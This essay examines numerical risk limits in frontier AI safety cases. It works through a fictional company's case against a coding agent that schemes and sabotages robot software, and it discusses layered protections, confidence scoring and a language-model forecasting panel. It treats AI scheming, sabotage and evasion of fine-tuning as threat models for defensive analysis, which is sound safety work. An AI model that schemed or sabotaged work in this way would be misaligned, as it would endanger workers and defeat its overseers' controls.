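For biological weapons, the evidence has improved since *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described existing studies as nascent and often speculative. A trial with novices can replace one guess with a measurement, and a larger trial with newer models would be better. But the number of people who would attempt an attack, and what they would do if they succeeded, remain matters of opinion. A developer can use the published estimates to argue that the risk deserves strong safeguards, but not to show that the remaining risk is below a strict limit, because forecasts differ 200-fold and the same system would be above many limits by one forecast and below them by another.

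Loss of control is the hardest risk to estimate because there are no past catastrophes or known attackers to study. Suppose tests show that a model that tried to cause harm would get past its safeguards 1 time in 1,000. If the probability that the model would try is anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000, the overall probability of harm is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. No trial or incident record can yet narrow the estimate of how likely the model is to try. A developer can instead assume that it will, as Balesni and colleagues did in their example, and report 1 in 1,000 as the risk under that assumption. That figure is probably far above the real risk, but other people can test it.

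## What happens when a numerical limit is put into the argument

After choosing a limit, a developer has to argue that its system stays below it. A team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce tried this for a fictional company, RobotCorp, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. It wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team focused on the danger that the agent schemes and sabotages that software.

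The 12-week project mainly aimed to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the safety cases they rely on, and the team calls its safety case a work in progress. In the scenario, the safety case only has to help RobotCorp's head of product development decide whether to pay for more safety work, so its gaps are excusable. But a real company that adopted a numerical limit would have to fill the same gaps.

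### A limit of 1 in 10,000

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm "over the next 3 months is less than 1 in 10,000". Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or causes more than one casualty. This definition is much more precise than "severe harm", and its financial threshold is a hundredth of the $1 billion that DeepMind's reviewers had to assume.

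The definition still does not specify how badly hurt someone must be to count as a casualty, so one worker losing an arm would apparently be acceptable, but two workers breaking their fingers might not be.

The period is also less simple than it looks. The company uses the agent for three months, but harm counts if it happens at any time in the life of the robots. That is sensible, since a robot sold this spring could crush someone in eight years. It also means that RobotCorp can't find out at the end of the three months whether its claim was true. If the company renewed the claim every quarter for ten years and only just met the limit each time, the total probability of unacceptable harm would be about

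40 × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 250.

The team lists the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open defeater. A derivation could start from the people at risk. The limit comes to about 1 in 2,500 a year. Suppose that 5,000 people work beside the robots and that every accident kills one of them. The average worker's annual risk from the agent is then at most

1 ÷ (2,500 × 5,000) = 1 in 12.5 million,

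which is well inside the range that the Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable. If only ten people work beside the robots, the figure is 1 in 25,000, which is outside that range. The same limit is therefore strict for a company with many customers and fairly loose for a company with few. RobotCorp would need to know how many people are exposed before it could defend its number, and the top-level claim doesn't mention them.

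### Dividing the limit

The team divides the limit among the ways harm could occur, much as Concorde's engineers divided theirs among possible failures. It gives half to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that does not, then splits the second half equally between mistakes by the agent and scheming. Scheming can cause harm either through the robots' software or through the agent's actions on RobotCorp's own systems.

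| Source of harm | Limit for three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming, through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | The most developed part; figure not yet justified |
| Scheming, through RobotCorp's own systems | No figure: "an acceptable residual risk" | Outline only |

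The first three rows already use up the whole limit:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

That leaves nothing for the fourth row, which goes back to "acceptable" instead of giving a figure. If the risk there were 1 in 80,000, the total would be 9 in 80,000, or about 1 in 8,900, and RobotCorp would exceed its limit even though every branch with a numerical limit had met it. The team notes that it has not yet set the shares for the two routes. It could fix this by giving each route 1 in 80,000, but the argument about the robots' software would then have to be twice as strong.

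A reviewer can find this gap just by adding fractions. If the team had written "acceptable" in all four rows, the safety case would have looked more consistent, and the reviewer could not have told that the parts did not fit together.

The equal shares are for convenience. Nothing suggests that mistakes and scheming are equally probable or equally hard to prevent. RobotCorp could allow 4 in 100,000 for mistakes and 1 in 100,000 for scheming, and the sum would still be 1 in 20,000. If mistakes were easy to catch but evidence about scheming was very hard to produce, the company should instead allow 1 in 100,000 for mistakes and 4 in 100,000 for scheming. Engineers should expect to revise the first division as they learn how much work each branch takes.

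Adding the shares also works only if every possible accident belongs to some branch. The team assigns each accident to a single branch by its dominant cause, and records as a defeater that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases. Suppose an employee with a grudge asks the agent for a slightly dangerous change and the agent makes a much more dangerous one. If the people responsible for the malice branch call this scheming, and those responsible for the scheming branch call it malice, nobody counts it. Counting it twice would be safer, since that only makes the total look too high.

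Three quarters of the limit depends on safety cases the team did not write, which would cover malice and mistakes. Leaving them out was reasonable for a short project, but a manager who saw "less than 1 in 10,000" at the top of the page could easily think the argument below supported the whole limit.

### What 1 in 40,000 demands of the evidence

The most direct way to show that a risk is below a limit is to use the system many times and count the failures. If the probability of harm in one deployment is *p*, the chance that *n* independent deployments all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small *p* the answer is close to

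*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

If *n* deployments pass without harm, the statistician can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*. The waterworks needed 3,000 perfect drills to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the same reason. For RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000,

*n* = 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 deployments.

Each deployment lasts three months, so a single company would need 30,000 years. A thousand companies doing the same thing would need 30 years, and would then have to wait for the last robots to reach the end of their working lives. One harmful accident along the way would raise the number of deployments needed to about 190,000.

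The deployments would also have to involve the same system. RobotCorp's claim applies to a particular version of the model with its surrounding software and permissions, and the team requires a new validation whenever one of these changes. Each new version of the model would therefore reset the count to zero.

The deployments also would not be independent, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a new type of robot triggered one of those flaws, thousands of companies could go from no accidents to many in the same week, and their earlier clean record would not have revealed the risk.

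Engineers get around such numbers by combining protections. Suppose, as the RobotCorp team does, that the agent is misaligned, and suppose that it makes exactly one attempt at sabotage in three months. Two protections stand between the attempt and an injured worker, and one of them is a physical limit on the robot's force. If each fails 1 time in 200 and the failures are unrelated, the probability of harm is

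1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000.

By the same rule as before, each protection needs 600 realistic trials without a failure. That comes to 1,200 trials in all, which a company could plausibly run, unlike 120,000 deployments. But this calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. If a common fault disabled both protections in 1 case out of 1,000, the probability of harm would be about 1 in 980, some 40 times the limit, and 600 trials of each protection on its own would not reveal it. The risk also grows with the number of attempts, so ten attempts in three months would make it about ten times as high.

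RobotCorp's safety case combines several protections, including physical limits that software cannot override. The team says it needs to do more work to justify the figure of 1 in 40,000 for the combination. The figure currently comes from dividing the overall limit, and nobody has calculated whether the protections achieve it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points to another source of evidence. Licensing authorities routinely make critical decisions about systems that nobody has built yet, based on earlier systems, component tests and well-established theory. The team thinks RobotCorp's system belongs in this group. That seems right for the robots, whose motors and brakes resemble those of earlier machines, but it is harder to accept for the agent, because no established theory predicts how often a coding agent will scheme.

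### Two places to put a probability

The figure of 1 in 40,000 is part of RobotCorp's claim. A reviewer also wants to know how confident to be that the claim is true, but the RobotCorp team did not assess this because the safety case was too immature.

An earlier group from the same taskforce had examined the question in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. It applied Assurance 2.0 to part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, whose conclusion contains no number. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who invented the method, assess confidence through the logic of the argument, probabilities, critics' attempts to defeat the argument, and the risks that remain.

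A developer can claim that "the system poses no cyber risk" or that "the probability of damage above $1 billion is below 1 per cent". The second claim is weaker but easier to support, since few people would have much confidence in any argument for the first. According to the taskforce group, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim if the aim is to argue for some level of risk. The engineers can then change the system or the argument until the probability meets the limit, whereas a confidence score calculated afterwards uses the same general rules for every safety case. The RobotCorp team later put its probability inside the claim.

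Some industries follow a standard instead of calculating confidence. Rushby (2017) gives the example of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Software at the most critical level has to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent checks, while software at the fourth level has to meet only 26, five of them with independent checks. The more serious a possible failure is, the more work the standard requires. Rushby points out that nobody knows how much confidence a developer loses by doing less of this work, and he treats that as a reason to try to quantify confidence. Frontier AI developers have no such standard, so they have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

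### Seven small doubts

The taskforce group worked with the fragment of the cyber argument that covers new kinds of attack nobody could have tested for. The claim is that the company will detect such an attack and take its model offline within seven days. That allows one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence applies to real conditions. The claim also rests on the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay, which makes seven elements in all.

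Assurance 2.0 offers two simple ways to combine the probabilities that the elements of an argument hold. If the elements are unrelated, an analyst can multiply the probabilities. Otherwise, the analyst can add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1, which gives a minimum confidence however the doubts are related. With invented inputs, including probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three steps given their evidence, multiplication gave a confidence of about 20 per cent. The second method gave a negative number, which the group rounded up to zero.

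The group then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent. If all seven elements are equally certain, each needs a probability of

0.95^(1/7) = 0.993, or 99.3 per cent.

By the same calculation, a safety case with 100 elements would need 99.95 per cent confidence in each. That figure would be very hard to justify for the last step, which depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. The group points out that even an overall target of 95 per cent might fall far short of what a dangerous system needs, and that Assurance 2.0 does not set a target. So safety engineers who calculate confidence still have to decide how much is enough, just as developers have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

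These rules have an odd side effect, which the group also notes: more thorough safety cases tend to get lower scores. Suppose that an engineer replaces a vague claim, to which reviewers had given 95 per cent, with three precise claims that get 97 per cent each. The argument is now easier to check, but the score drops to

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 91 per cent.

Either the reviewers were too generous to the vague claim or the three doubts overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts raise the result to allow for the extra rigour. The group calls such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and a company that wanted to release a model could use them to get the score it needed.

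A better way to raise confidence is to support the same claim with separate arguments. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. The group suggests that future work should try arguments of this kind, because the fragment it studied fails if any one element fails.

### Fifty simulated experts

Someone has to estimate the probability for each element. The taskforce group wanted to use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. It had no access to human experts, so it used 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o-mini, and told them to play roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The process ended when the copies' estimates were close together, or after five rounds. Copies whose answers changed little between rounds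 were given more weight in the final average.

The group first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It reports that the panel was better *calibrated* than the website's human forecasters, meaning that events it gave a 70 per cent chance, for example, happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. The panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities than the humans did. That may help with questions about politics or business, but it is a drawback when the task is to distinguish a probability of 1 in 40,000 from 1 in 4,000.

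The group then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The panel put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19 per cent. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. This is not a forecast for a finished version, because the group expects further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these problems.

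The meaning of some of the answers is unclear. One defeater is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", which the panel put at 69 per cent. Some attacks certainly do stay secret for a long time, so if the statement is about any attack at all, the answer should be close to 100 per cent. If it is about enough attacks to undermine the argument, somebody has to specify how many that is. Until then, the statement is as vague as "acceptable risk", even with a precise number attached.

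When the group repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The group considers this a major advantage over human experts, whose judgements outsiders can't easily reproduce. But a repeatable method can still be wrong by the same amount every time. All 50 experts were the same model, so they probably shared blind spots, and giving more weight to those who changed their minds least may only reward stubbornness. In SaferAI's study, simulated experts gave much lower figures than real ones for some quantities. A newer model might do better, but checking this would require data on real cybersecurity outcomes, which are scarce.

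The group concludes that credible numbers are very hard to get but still recommends the exercise. Writing the argument out this way made the group state assumptions that the template leaves implicit, such as that there is no delay between the three steps. They could also rank the defeaters by how likely each was to hold, how much it would lower confidence, and how much work it would take to resolve. A team with two weeks left before a decision could use such a ranking even if every probability in it were somewhat wrong.

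The exercise also revealed a problem that more careful estimates would not solve. If someone doubts that the company would notice a new kind of attack, Assurance 2.0 calls for assessing the resulting risk. But nobody can estimate the damage from an attack that is still unknown. The group suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to limit the damage and recover.

### The evidence about confidence scores

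Safety engineers doubted such calculations long before anyone applied them to AI. At NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined proposed methods (12, according to Rushby) in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give working engineers trustworthy results. The inventors usually presented an example with a plausible result, and they seldom ran controlled experiments or checked old safety cases to see whether the scores had been right. Some of the methods also gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service.

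*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive one. Several doubted that anyone could reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single number.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these faults. They calculate probabilities only after they have checked that the argument is sound, and they choose rules that tend to understate confidence. In the abstract of a later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they state that the counterexamples used against other methods do not work against theirs.

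This answers only half of the criticism. Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that nobody had checked whether the method gives correct answers, and a method that handles every known counterexample can still give wrong ones. The taskforce group's study does not check this either, because it is another illustrative example. The group more or less acknowledges this when it describes the study's aim as a concrete application of the method.

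Bloomfield and Rushby, however, consider the absolute values of the scores to be of little significance and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments and for less critical systems. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on a software tool that supports the method, likewise limits the scores to tracking the strong and weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments and assessing residual risks, and rules them out for overall decisions. An AI system that could kill a thousand people is not a less critical system. A developer who gave "97 per cent confidence" in its safety as a reason to release it could not cite Bloomfield and Rushby for support.

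### When the argument may be wrong

A simple formula shows how much a small doubt about the argument can matter when the limit is very low. Suppose that the argument puts the probability of harm at no more than *p*, and that there is a chance *x* that the argument is wrong. If nobody knows anything about the risk in that case, the worst assumption is that harm is certain. The overall probability of harm can then be as high as

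(1 − *x*)*p* + *x*.

For *p* = 1 in 40,000 and *x* = 1 per cent, this gives

0.99 × 0.000025 + 0.01 = 0.010025, or about 1 in 100.

A reviewer who is 99 per cent confident in RobotCorp's argument about scheming can therefore rule out, on that basis alone, only a risk above about 1 in 100. That is about 400 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the reviewer's 1 per cent doubt about the argument. Replacing the claim of 1 in 40,000 with "the agent cannot cause harm" (*p* = 0) would lower the result only to exactly 1 in 100, so the developer would gain almost nothing unless it also gave a better argument.

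To reduce the doubt itself to 1 in 40,000, the reviewer would have to be 99.9975 per cent confident. If that doubt is divided equally among the elements of an argument with only seven, each can carry a doubt of no more than 1 in 280,000. Nobody is that confident in a claim about how a language model will behave, and people are rarely that confident in claims about anything else.

The worst case is usually too pessimistic. An argument can be wrong because someone misread a graph, and the system may still be harmless. If *r* is the probability of harm when the argument is wrong, the overall probability is at most

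(1 − *x*)*p* + *xr*.

The table gives the result for *p* = 1 in 40,000.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Harm then certain | Harm then 1 in 100 | Harm then 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 980 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

All nine results are above the limit of 1 in 40,000, because the argument uses up the whole limit and leaves no room for doubt. RobotCorp could make room by aiming for a lower risk than the limit requires. If its argument supported 1 in 80,000, with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm in that case, the overall figure would be

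0.99 × 1/80,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 45,000,

which is just inside the limit. A developer should therefore decide at the start how much of the limit to keep back for its own errors.

### Spending effort where the risk is

It is very hard to show by argument that a system meets a strict numerical limit on risk. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year. Even if a developer's main argument showed that the risk was zero, a 1 per cent chance that the argument was wrong would mean that the risk in that case had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year. Few developers of a powerful system could show that today. Critics who ask for such a limit should expect an honest developer to say that it can't show its system meets it. The limit is the wrong one to ask for unless they would accept a delayed or cancelled release as the result.

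Defenders of qualitative safety cases can fairly say that adding a numerical limit did not strengthen the RobotCorp team's argument. But a developer who writes "the risk is acceptable" may also be wrong 1 time in 100, and its customers run the same risk whether or not anyone calculates it. The calculation at least shows the developer where to spend its money. If RobotCorp's argument had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and harm were then certain, lowering *p* from 1 in 40,000 to zero would barely change the overall risk. A physical limit on the robots' force that worked whatever the agent did could lower the overall risk many times over, because it would lower *r*. The engineers would have doubts about the physical limit too, but they could test it on a bench in an afternoon.

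A limit also lets the company ask whether the project is worth its cost. The RobotCorp team admits that it never compared the cost of the protections and the evidence with the programming time that the agent would save. With a limit of 1 in 40,000 written down, an engineer could price the 1,200 trials, add an allowance for common faults and uncertainty, and give the total to the head of product development. Other ways to get the software written faster might be better value, such as training the company's programmers, hiring cheaper ones abroad or buying better conventional tools.
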